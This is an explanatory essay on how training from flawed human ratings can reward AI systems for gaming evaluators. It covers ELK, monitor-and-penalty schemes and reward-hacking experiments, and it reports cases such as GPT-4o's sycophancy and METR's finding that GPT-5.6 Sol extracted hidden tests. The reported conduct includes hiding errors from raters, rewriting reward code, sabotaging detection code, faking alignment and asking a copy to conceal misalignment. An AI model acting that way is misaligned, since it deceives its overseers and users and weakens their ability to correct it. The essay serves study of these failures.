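In an example adapted from one of theirs, with invented numbers, option a is worth −1,000, b is worth 5 and c is worth 10. The evaluator recognises b, but a and c look identical to her, and she gives each a 50% chance. Her feedback on a and c therefore reveals only their average, −495. A return function that assigns 10 to a and −1,000 to c has the same average, so it fits her feedback perfectly. A policy that maximises this function chooses a and loses 1,010 points compared with the best option. The loss has no upper limit, because a could be worse by any amount.

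Ordinary RLHF would have done much better. It would have scored both a and c at −495, chosen b and lost 5 points. So correctly modelling what an evaluator believes can lead to a worse choice if the learning method then selects the wrong one of several return functions that fit.

The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator sees everything, and in some cases where she doesn't. In the NumPy example, the designers can learn the value of skipping from logs that she interprets without any doubt. The average for the silent log then has only one unknown, the value of a quiet success, so they can solve for it. This assumes that value attaches to individual states.

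Noise can be harmless too. Suppose two options, worth −1 and 2, each produce their own typical observation two-thirds of the time and the other's one-third of the time. A rational evaluator who starts out thinking the options equally likely values the two observations at 0 and 1. Designers who know how the noise works can recover the true gap of 3 from the believed gap of 1. Timing can also separate hidden states. If two states look the same but tend to last for different lengths, short and long delays reflect different mixtures of the two, and comparing the mixtures reveals the value of each state.

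The researchers tried the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two for each installation example. Ordinary RLHF learned a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method learned the best policy in three. It failed on the even-odds CUDA installation, where the policy it learned still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback can't rule out that the evaluator prefers suppression. The long shot has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck.

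If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But somebody has to specify those beliefs, and they can differ from person to person. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead works with features of what happened, and assumes that the evaluator's return function is a weighted sum of them. Where ambiguity remains, the paper suggests using prior knowledge of what human-like return functions look like to choose among the candidate return functions, but leaves the method to future work.

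### The vault and the two reporters

The system itself may have the information that the evaluator lacks, so she could try asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine the SmartVault, a vault that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. If one of them puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the forecast looks excellent whether or not the diamond is still there.

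To forecast the video accurately, the predictor may have to represent the photograph and the theft. People could therefore train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" They would train it on simple situations where they were confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in that training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents as having happened. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. They agree whenever the person is right. But when the photograph is in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

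Mistakes in the training answers make this worse, because a human simulator reproduces them and a direct translator doesn't. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem, points out that even flawless answers give the system no reason to prefer one way of answering to the other. As in the example with options a and c, the feedback can't distinguish two functions that agree on everything the person can check.

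Training might favour the reporter that simulates a person over the one that translates, because simulating could be simpler and faster. Translating requires a mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls this mapping the core difficulty.

In *ELK prize results*, the organisation later reviewed outside proposals for telling the reporters apart. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state, because a human simulator's answers depend only on the video, while a direct translator's also change with hidden facts. However, a human simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would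 vary as much as the training requires but carry no information about the diamond.

### More cameras and more logs

Letting the evaluator see more fully solves the problem in the CUDA example, provided the agent can't alter the new record. A full list of commands would show every suppressed error, so a hidden failure would be rated at its true value of −5 and hiding would average 3 at even odds. The list would also show that an agent that stopped after the drivers had hidden nothing, which removes the overjustification in the long-shot case.

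For this to work in general, any two outcomes the policy could produce that differ in value must leave different records. The evaluator also has to read the record. Lang and colleagues expect real cases to involve logs of thousands of lines, and an evaluator who doesn't read the line showing an error will miss it just as if the agent had suppressed it.

The situation is different when the policy can influence the record. An extra camera in the vault makes a theft harder to hide, because the planning algorithm must also control what that camera shows, but a hidden theft still earns a good rating. The model of installations and logs leaves out the most direct kind of influence, where the system itself tells people how things went. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely claims that they are growing.

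An evaluator could assume the worst whenever a record is missing. At even odds this works, because 100% suspicion is above the 83% threshold. In the long-shot case it leads to the futile attempts in the table. It also penalises an honest system whose record went missing by accident.

Occasional full inspections take less work than complete records. Suppose an auditor shows the evaluator everything that happened in a random share of the even-odds runs, and the reward comes directly from her ratings. If she only corrects her rating, she has to inspect two-thirds of the runs to stop hiding failures from raising the average reward. If she also deducts 20 points for every hidden failure she finds, inspecting 9% of the runs is enough.

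*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of combining inspection with a penalty. In its model, a monitor sees the full run and writes a critique, which a verifier then scores. The score is +c if the critique correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. The monitor tries to maximise this score, and the agent receives its ordinary rating minus λ times the score.

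They prove that with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is free of deception, provided that some optimal policy is honest and that every deceptive policy satisfies

λ × expected score > evaluation error of the deceptive policy − evaluation error of the honest one

where evaluation error means J_obs − J. At even odds, hiding has an evaluation error of 1.5 and the visible attempt has none. If only hidden failures count as deception, they occur in half the runs, so the condition requires a penalty of more than 3 points for each. More than 2 would actually be enough, because hiding also loses half a point of real value.

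With an imperfect verifier, the result still holds if the error in the verifier's average score is less than c/2 for every critique, and if the penalty meets a stricter version of the condition. The true scores of correct and incorrect critiques differ by at least c, so errors smaller than c/2 can't reverse their order. This limit on errors is demanding because it must hold for every critique the monitor could write, and training the monitor to score well with the verifier pushes it towards false accusations that the verifier accepts. Checking a specific accusation against a full record may well be easier than judging a run from its log, but the verifier's errors now matter in the same way as the evaluator's did.

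An equilibrium without deception also isn't necessarily a good one. In the long shot, the penalty would discourage hiding, but of the two honest options, stopping after the drivers would still get −4.4 and the visible attempt −2.5, so the agent would go on making the futile attempt. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to take the monitor's all-clear into account when she rates the run.

Some of what an evaluator needs to know hasn't happened yet when she gives her rating. *RLHS* (2025) calls this problem human misprediction and separates it from the one that Lang and colleagues study, where everything of value happens during the interaction. A customer who gives a shopping assistant full marks may find out a week later that the product doesn't do what she needs, which even a complete record of the conversation wouldn't have shown her.

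## Whether training finds the evaluator's errors and makes ratings the aim

Critics dispute both the learning claim and the aim claim, and the oldest evidence on their side comes from image recognition.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist about AI, and Doomimir, who expects it to kill everyone. Simplicia finds it plausible "as philosophy" that systematic errors in human ratings favour gaming the training process. But she points out that image classifiers learn well from data in which most of the labels are wrong, and asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

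She has in mind experiments by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They took standard image collections and, for every correctly labelled example, added many more with labels picked at random. In the most extreme case, they added 100 random labels for each correct one to a collection of handwritten digits, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 by chance alone. A small network trained on this data still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

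This works because random wrong labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct ones all pull the same way. The network does need more data, however. The digit classifier needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested lopsided errors, which are closer to human bias. They added twenty labels for each correct one, so that about 14% of the labels were right, and made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one.

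So the right label can be rare, but it has to be more common than any single wrong label. A classifier that learns the label frequencies exactly will give the right digit a probability of 14% and every other digit less. Its accuracy is then 100%, because accuracy counts only its top choice. When raters compare two answers, there is only one wrong choice, so the right one stops being the most common once most raters are wrong.

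This can happen even when the ratings are good overall. Suppose raters choose correctly in 90% of ordinary comparisons. In one comparison in twenty, the worse answer contains an invented citation, and raters choose correctly only 30% of the time. Overall, 87% of the choices are right, far more than in the noisiest of Rolnick's data. But a reward model that can detect the invented citations will learn to favour them.

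The noise in the image experiments could not have this effect, because a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but not on anything else about the image. For example, the researchers never mislabelled sevens with a crossbar more often than other sevens. They also assumed that nobody had chosen the errors to do harm.

Another difference is that a policy chooses its own outputs, whereas a classifier is tested on images it didn't choose. If the classifier fails on 5% of them, it loses five points of accuracy. Training moves the policy towards the outputs that the reward model overrates, so invented citations would not stay at one comparison in twenty. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on why image classifiers can be fooled, describes how a network that is almost always right can still fail badly on inputs that someone has searched for. The usual remedy is to add those inputs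 to the training data with correct labels, but that doesn't help if the people who supply the labels are making the mistake.

When most raters are right, noise also harms a reward model more than a classifier. The Bradley–Terry formula scores the correct answer 2.9 higher than the wrong one if 95% of raters prefer it, but only 0.2 higher if 55% do. A classifier would choose correctly in both cases, but a policy that starts out giving the two answers equally often and trains at strength 1 ends up right 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. A liking for longer answers can also easily outweigh a lead of 0.2.

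Simplicia's comparison is reassuring about errors scattered across all kinds of answers, but not about a recognisable kind of answer that misleads most raters.

### What the policy never tries

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different step. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically become something the system wants. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about rubbish, so those are strengthened. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never guided its actions.

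His essay concerns algorithms such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, which gives a concrete test of whether training has made ratings the system's aim.

Textbook theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that Turner says don't hold in practice. The theorems assume that the algorithm learns the value of every action, which requires trying each one at least once, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a person who never takes cocaine doesn't become addicted, however rewarding it would have been.

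This objection to the learning claim is serious for behaviour that is rare at the start of training. If a policy offers its rater a bribe in one answer out of ten million, a training run of a million answers has about a 90% chance of containing no bribes. The objection is weak for flattery or a confident tone, which language models learn from human writing before anyone rates their answers.

A policy can also reach rare behaviour gradually. A vague answer might get a higher rating if it sounds confident, a higher one again if it adds a statistic, and a still higher one if it invents a source for the statistic. Each step makes the next more likely, so training can reach invented sources even if the starting policy almost never produced them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre describes a similar process, in which accidental misrepresentation develops into deception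 because training keeps whatever the raters miss. But every step has to raise the rating. If raters catch invented statistics, the policy has to reach invented sources some other way. What training finds therefore depends on how raters score the behaviours between the starting policy's and the highest-rated one.

Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours reaching goals, reaching red objects and getting reward.

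### When ratings and good work come apart

That last reply holds only if reward always accompanies the goal, and with human raters it sometimes doesn't. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considers a powerful network that learns a wide range of tasks from human feedback, including software development and writing novels. She argues that a system capable enough to understand how people train it does better by pursuing high ratings, because it loses nothing when the ratings match what the designers intended and gains when they differ. Doomimir calls pursuing ratings in this way "playing the training game".

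The argument works well against the idea that training on flawed ratings favours a policy that does good work. It works less well against Turner's picture, in which the policy picks up a collection of habits, some of them bad. Suppose there are 100 training tasks. On 90 of them, good work earns the highest rating, 8. On the other ten, a flawed answer earns 9 and good work earns 7. Six of those ten involve familiar weaknesses in the raters, such as a liking for flattery, and four involve mistakes the raters make only once.

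| Policy | 90 tasks rated correctly | 6 with familiar errors | 4 with one-off errors | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always does good work | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.90 |
| Does good work, with habits that exploit familiar errors | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.02 |
| Works out what the raters will approve | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.10 |

The policy that works out what raters will approve gets the highest average. Its lead over the policy with bad habits averages 0.08 points and comes entirely from the four one-off errors. It would lose that lead if it misjudged the raters on one other task and got 0 instead of 8. Cotra's argument favours the pursuit of ratings over bad habits only if the system predicts its raters very well and their errors are too varied for habits to cover.

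Training on many different tasks makes the second condition more plausible. Turner partly agrees, noting that every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen maze-solving skills. But he adds that the same training rewards a system just as much for doing the rewarded activities without thinking about reward.

The order in which a system learns things also matters. Turner expects concerns such as tidying up rubbish to form before the system knows anything about reward, and then to work against any later interest in reward. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so from the start, rewards can strengthen reasoning about what a grader wants. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

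Simplicia thinks pretraining on text makes the problem less likely. She thinks Doomimir is imagining an already-formed schemer put into a training run, whereas a language model mostly imitates what it has read. Doomimir replies that this is true only for now, because systems that do powerful work will need to search for ways to achieve goals. He also thinks an imitator's behaviour reveals little about what it is aiming for.

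They then disagree about what training data can determine. As Simplicia understands it, the case for near-certain disaster relies partly on counting the goals a powerful system could have, almost none of which are friendly. She points out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can never generalise, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Yet small networks trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, learn a method that solves the rest. Counting the bad solutions doesn't tell us how likely training is to find one. Doomimir answers that clock arithmetic, unlike messier tasks, has a single consistent solution.

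In Simplicia's other example, a system was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignored coins elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that particular failure.

The fix is harder with human ratings than that question suggests. The designers only had to know where the coin was to move it. To teach a system to prefer good work to work that raters approve, they need correctly rated examples where the two differ. Raters can't provide such examples for errors they don't notice.

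In the discussion below the dialogue, Davis raises a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015, much like the later one between the vault's two reporters. A system that labels videos could predict the labels people would give or model what the videos contain. Only a system that predicts people's labels might answer "apple" to a video that just offers $100 for that label. Christiano expected a search for the simplest program to find the system that predicts people, and a search for small circuits to find the one that models the contents. Davis concludes that the outcome depends on how a particular AI learns to generalise, which an argument about perfect maximisation can't settle.

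### Tyre and Wentworth on errors and motives

The exchange between Tyre and Wentworth covers similar ground but goes further into what a system trained on ratings would aim for. Wentworth makes one exception to his rule that ratings must be roughly right everywhere. He allows larger errors for outcomes that both the ratings and people's real values place very low, because no system that maximises either would choose them. Tyre adds that errors about situations that never arise don't matter. But he expects powerful AI to create situations that nobody has rated or imagined, so his requirement is nearly the same as Wentworth's.

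Errors that are small at each step can add up to a large one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix what people want with what they believe will lead to it. As an invented example, suppose that finishing a project earns 10 points and ends the task, and that a manager awards 0.1 points for every step that looks like useful preparation. A system that keeps preparing and never finishes earns 20 points over 200 steps. No single award is wrong by more than 0.1, but the error in the 2e bound has to be the total, which is 20.

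Tyre wonders whether people could avoid the problem by rating a fixed collection of outcomes from news reports or fiction, so that no policy would be adapting to the raters while they worked. He then recognizes that someone would use the ratings to build a reward model, and a policy trained on that model would learn to exploit it.

He also asks whether enough data would help. With a trillion examples of happy situations, an AI would only have to get every aspect that matters roughly right, rather than find one exact definition of happiness. Tyre would accept a concept of happiness that included people running as software, but he would be horrified by one that included lifelike shells with no conscious experience.

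Wentworth thinks that an AI would probably form a human-like concept of happiness even without labels, but he doubts that its plans would aim at that concept. He expects them to aim at high ratings instead, for the same reason Cotra does, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't change that.

Tyre replies that the motives would be mixed, and that even partial concern for people would count against the more ruthless plans. In Wentworth's example of such a plan, an AI locks its raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objects that people would penalise anything like this in training, so if a system did it, the training wouldn't have worked at all.

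Wentworth answers with a case in which the training appears to work perfectly. Suppose people test the AI in a simulation, and it aims for high ratings from the real raters. It leaves the simulated people alone because the real raters are watching and would mark it down. Outside the simulation, the same aim gives it a reason to put the real raters in the suits. The AI needs only an accurate understanding of its situation, not a plan to deceive anyone or an interest in anything beyond its current task. Penalising the behaviour in simulation would then strengthen the aim that causes it outside the simulation.

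This leads Tyre to a problem in his own position. He thinks safety requires the AI to generalise from its penalties, but not too far. He wants it to learn from penalties for stabbing and shooting people that it mustn't violate anyone's body. An AI that generalised too little might learn only not to stab people with pine-handled knives, and consider a birch handle a clever way round the rule. One that generalised too far would explain every penalty by how the raters behave. All the penalties would then teach it to get good ratings, and none would protect anybody once it could control the ratings.

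Tyre hopes that training would produce that level, because "don't hurt people" is a simpler idea than a detailed model of the rating process and is available earlier. Wentworth thinks that capable systems would go past it. He argues that a system is general roughly to the extent that it plans towards a target using a model of the world, rather than relying on fixed urges. People have many urges because evolution gave them barely enough planning ability to build a civilisation. An AI trained beyond that point should have fewer. He makes an exception if the decisive jump in ability comes after training, for example because somebody finds better prompts.

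Tyre isn't sure that generality works this way. GPT-4 struck him as fairly general, and he guesses that it is closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner with a target. He also notes how well evolution made people seek status, even in careers that no ancestor could have imagined. He finds this encouraging because it shows that an aim can survive a complete change of circumstances. The example also supports Turner, since selection for descendants produced a desire for status, which used to accompany having them. But status is more or less a rating by other people, so the example is also somewhat worrying for anyone who hopes training won't make ratings the aim.

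By the end, Tyre accepts that a very intelligent learner would tend to discover that the rating process is the true explanation of its rewards. He considers this a good guess about systems that will probably surprise everyone. They still disagree about whether simpler motives from early training would survive, and about how confidently anyone can argue about such systems in advance.

They also leave open how much seeing inside the system would help. Tyre suggests that ratings might be safe if the raters knew everything the AI knew, but Wentworth says only "maybe". Training could still select fixed habits that exploit the raters without the AI ever thinking about those habits, so a complete record of its thoughts wouldn't reveal them. Training would then have found the raters' errors without making ratings the AI's aim, and people would still get bad work that they had rated highly.

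### Models trained on exploitable rewards

Experiments can test part of this by training a model on rewards with known flaws and then looking for changes in other situations. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattery of a user's political views and moving on to altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in fewer than one trial in 500. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never did.

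The result partly supports both sides. The model generalised from flattery to tampering without being trained to tamper. But it nearly always passed up a clear opportunity to raise its own reward, which is hard to reconcile with reward being its main aim.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues found a stronger effect in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a flawed scoring method on a harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to exploit scoring methods in new settings. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. The preference for less knowledgeable graders is close to what we would expect if ratings had become the models' aim, because such graders make high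 scores easier to get without improving the work. However, the models learned by copying finished examples of score-seeking. The experiment shows that score-seeking spreads to new situations once a model has learned it, but not whether training on flawed ratings would produce it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through additional training documents. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the test system counted as success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that were known to be vulnerable to these tricks.

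The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to show much more misconduct of other kinds in tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made it behave well in conversations, but it still showed some of the misconduct on longer tasks with tools.

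This is good evidence that rewarding exploits can change a system far beyond the exploits themselves. It is weaker evidence that training makes high ratings the model's aim, because sabotaging the code earned no reward, and a model aiming only for high scores would have had no reason to do it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that training it to cheat therefore strengthened those too.

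In their most informative experiment, they kept the rewards the same but told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Two models can therefore be rewarded for the same exploits and learn quite different things from them. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, and that the goals a system develops depend on that reasoning.

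In that experiment, the evaluator was a set of programming tests, and the model had read that the tricks were cheating. Human raters also reward mistakes that neither they nor the model recognise. If raters approve a persuasive but wrong answer, the model may not represent that answer as a trick, and training could then change its behaviour only by making such answers more common.

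## Reported cases, from a simulated robot to deployed assistants

A program computed the score in most well-known cases of reward hacking, but in a few the scorer was a person or a crowd of voters. Those few cases bear more directly on the argument about human ratings.

### Programs that kept the score

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route rather than for getting round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track,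 but it still scored 20% more on average than human players.

The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a player who scored well would also finish the race. If anything, the boat race supports using human evaluators, because anyone watching the boat circle in flames would have given it a low mark. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

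*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 cases of behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to overlook until a failure makes them obvious. In another case, a simulated robot learned to "walk" by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator.

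Krakovna and colleagues warn that better learning algorithms can make a small mistake in the reward more serious, because they may find intricate exploits where weaker algorithms may find only solutions close to the intended one. The same ability also produces welcome surprises, such as Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a pivotal move that experts did not expect. The researchers know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. The Lego block exploit is obvious at a glance, but when a solution is harder to understand, somebody has to judge it and may judge it wrongly.

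In June 2026, weaknesses in a set of automatically scored tasks made one measurement uncertain by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

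METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts:

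| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its usual rule understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and overstates it if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success.

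METR tested a finished model, so the result doesn't show which rewards taught it to cheat. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. But the gap between 11 and 270 hours shows how much a program's score can depend on whether people check the work behind it.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model and shared incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had also chosen not to train against the model's written reasoning, because a penalty for stating bad intentions could teach a model to conceal them. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training might have taught them to evade the monitoring. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally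 have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### A hand in front of the camera

The simulated robot hand mentioned earlier is the standard example of a human judge's mistake. Krakovna and colleagues describe four agents that gamed an objective, and the robot hand is the only one that people rated.

OpenAI reports that the hand appeared to grasp the object by moving between it and the camera. A single camera image shows the direction of each thing in view but not its distance. Size is a weak clue to distance, since a hand 95 centimetres from the camera looks only about 5% larger than it would at one metre.

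Raters also had little time to notice such clues. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues published, contractors spent three to five seconds comparing each pair of short clips, with instructions to judge only what they saw happen. The paper leaves out the hand experiment, whose raters may have worked under different conditions. But a careful person following those instructions could easily have approved the false grasp.

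OpenAI gives no details of how the behaviour developed. One plausible explanation is that early in training, the hand almost never grasped the object but often passed in front of it by chance. Clips of this looked better than clips of the hand elsewhere, so training made it more common. The false grasp is also easier to learn, because it requires the right position in only two dimensions instead of three. As long as the two looked equally good, the ratings didn't reward the policy for learning the real grasp instead. If this explanation is right, an evaluator's error can do harm even when the bad behaviour only ties with the good one, provided the bad behaviour is easier to find.

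OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. Raters could then tell a hand in front of the object from a hand around it, and mark down the former, without any more expertise. Because the lines improved what people could see, their use as a remedy suggests that the ratings themselves were wrong, and not just the reward model's predictions. The published evidence is only a short description and an animation, with no count of false grasps before and after the change.

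Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks whose standard scoring formulas penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person can't see torques in a video, so they removed the penalty to make the formulas better represent what people could judge. This makes human and programmed feedback easier to compare, but a designer who cared about wear on the joints would need another way to measure it.

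Human ratings can also differ from a programmed score in a helpful way. In Enduro, a racing game in which players have to overtake other cars, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns little from the game's score. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which meant they overrated near misses by the standard of the score. The policy trained on their choices still did better than a similar one trained on the score.

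### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the assistant had begun uncritically praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A later OpenAI account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

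OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

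Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose that the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary signal + w × user feedback

and that the primary signal scores a balanced answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. Flattery earns the higher total when 3w > 2(1 − w), which means when w is above 40%. If w starts at 20%, a change that raises it by 15 percentage points leaves the balanced answer ahead. A second change of the same size takes w to 50%, and flattery wins by half a point.

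OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

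The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. Such tests use thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, so they can contain the same error as the new reward signal. If users overrate flattery, a more flattering model scores well in both training and the test. The expert testers were the only evaluators who noticed anything wrong. OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

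OpenAI monitored the release for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Unlike the people who judged the robot hand, ChatGPT's users could read everything they rated, so nothing like the white lines would have helped. But they could not foresee how constant agreement would affect them over the following weeks. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it put more emphasis on the balance between reward signals. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps only if users come to dislike flattery, but correcting the balance could work even if they don't.

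A user who enjoyed the praise may not have made a mistake by his own standard. His rating is an error by the designers' standard, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

The episode is the most important reported case for the learning claim, because the ratings came from real users and the trained model reached the public. The cause is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The same update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI has seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions, and neither account reports such a comparison.

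The episode is even weaker evidence for the claim that a model aims for human approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update uses a definition of sycophancy in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues that approval. OpenAI's accounts don't show that GPT-4o did this rather than picking up a habit of agreeing with users and praising them.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early phase in which interested users could try a model and comment before release.

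Expert testers are human evaluators and also make mistakes, but far less optimisation pressure acts on those mistakes. Training repeatedly adjusts a model against the reward signals, while testers only help decide whether to release a finished candidate. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even if testers had chosen each one from several candidates, the selection pressure would have been weak.

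### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select for a crowd's mistakes without using the crowd's ratings as a training reward. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets anyone enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. The ranking is influential in the press and the AI industry, so developers have a strong reason to do well in it.

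*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers, with a crowd as the evaluator.

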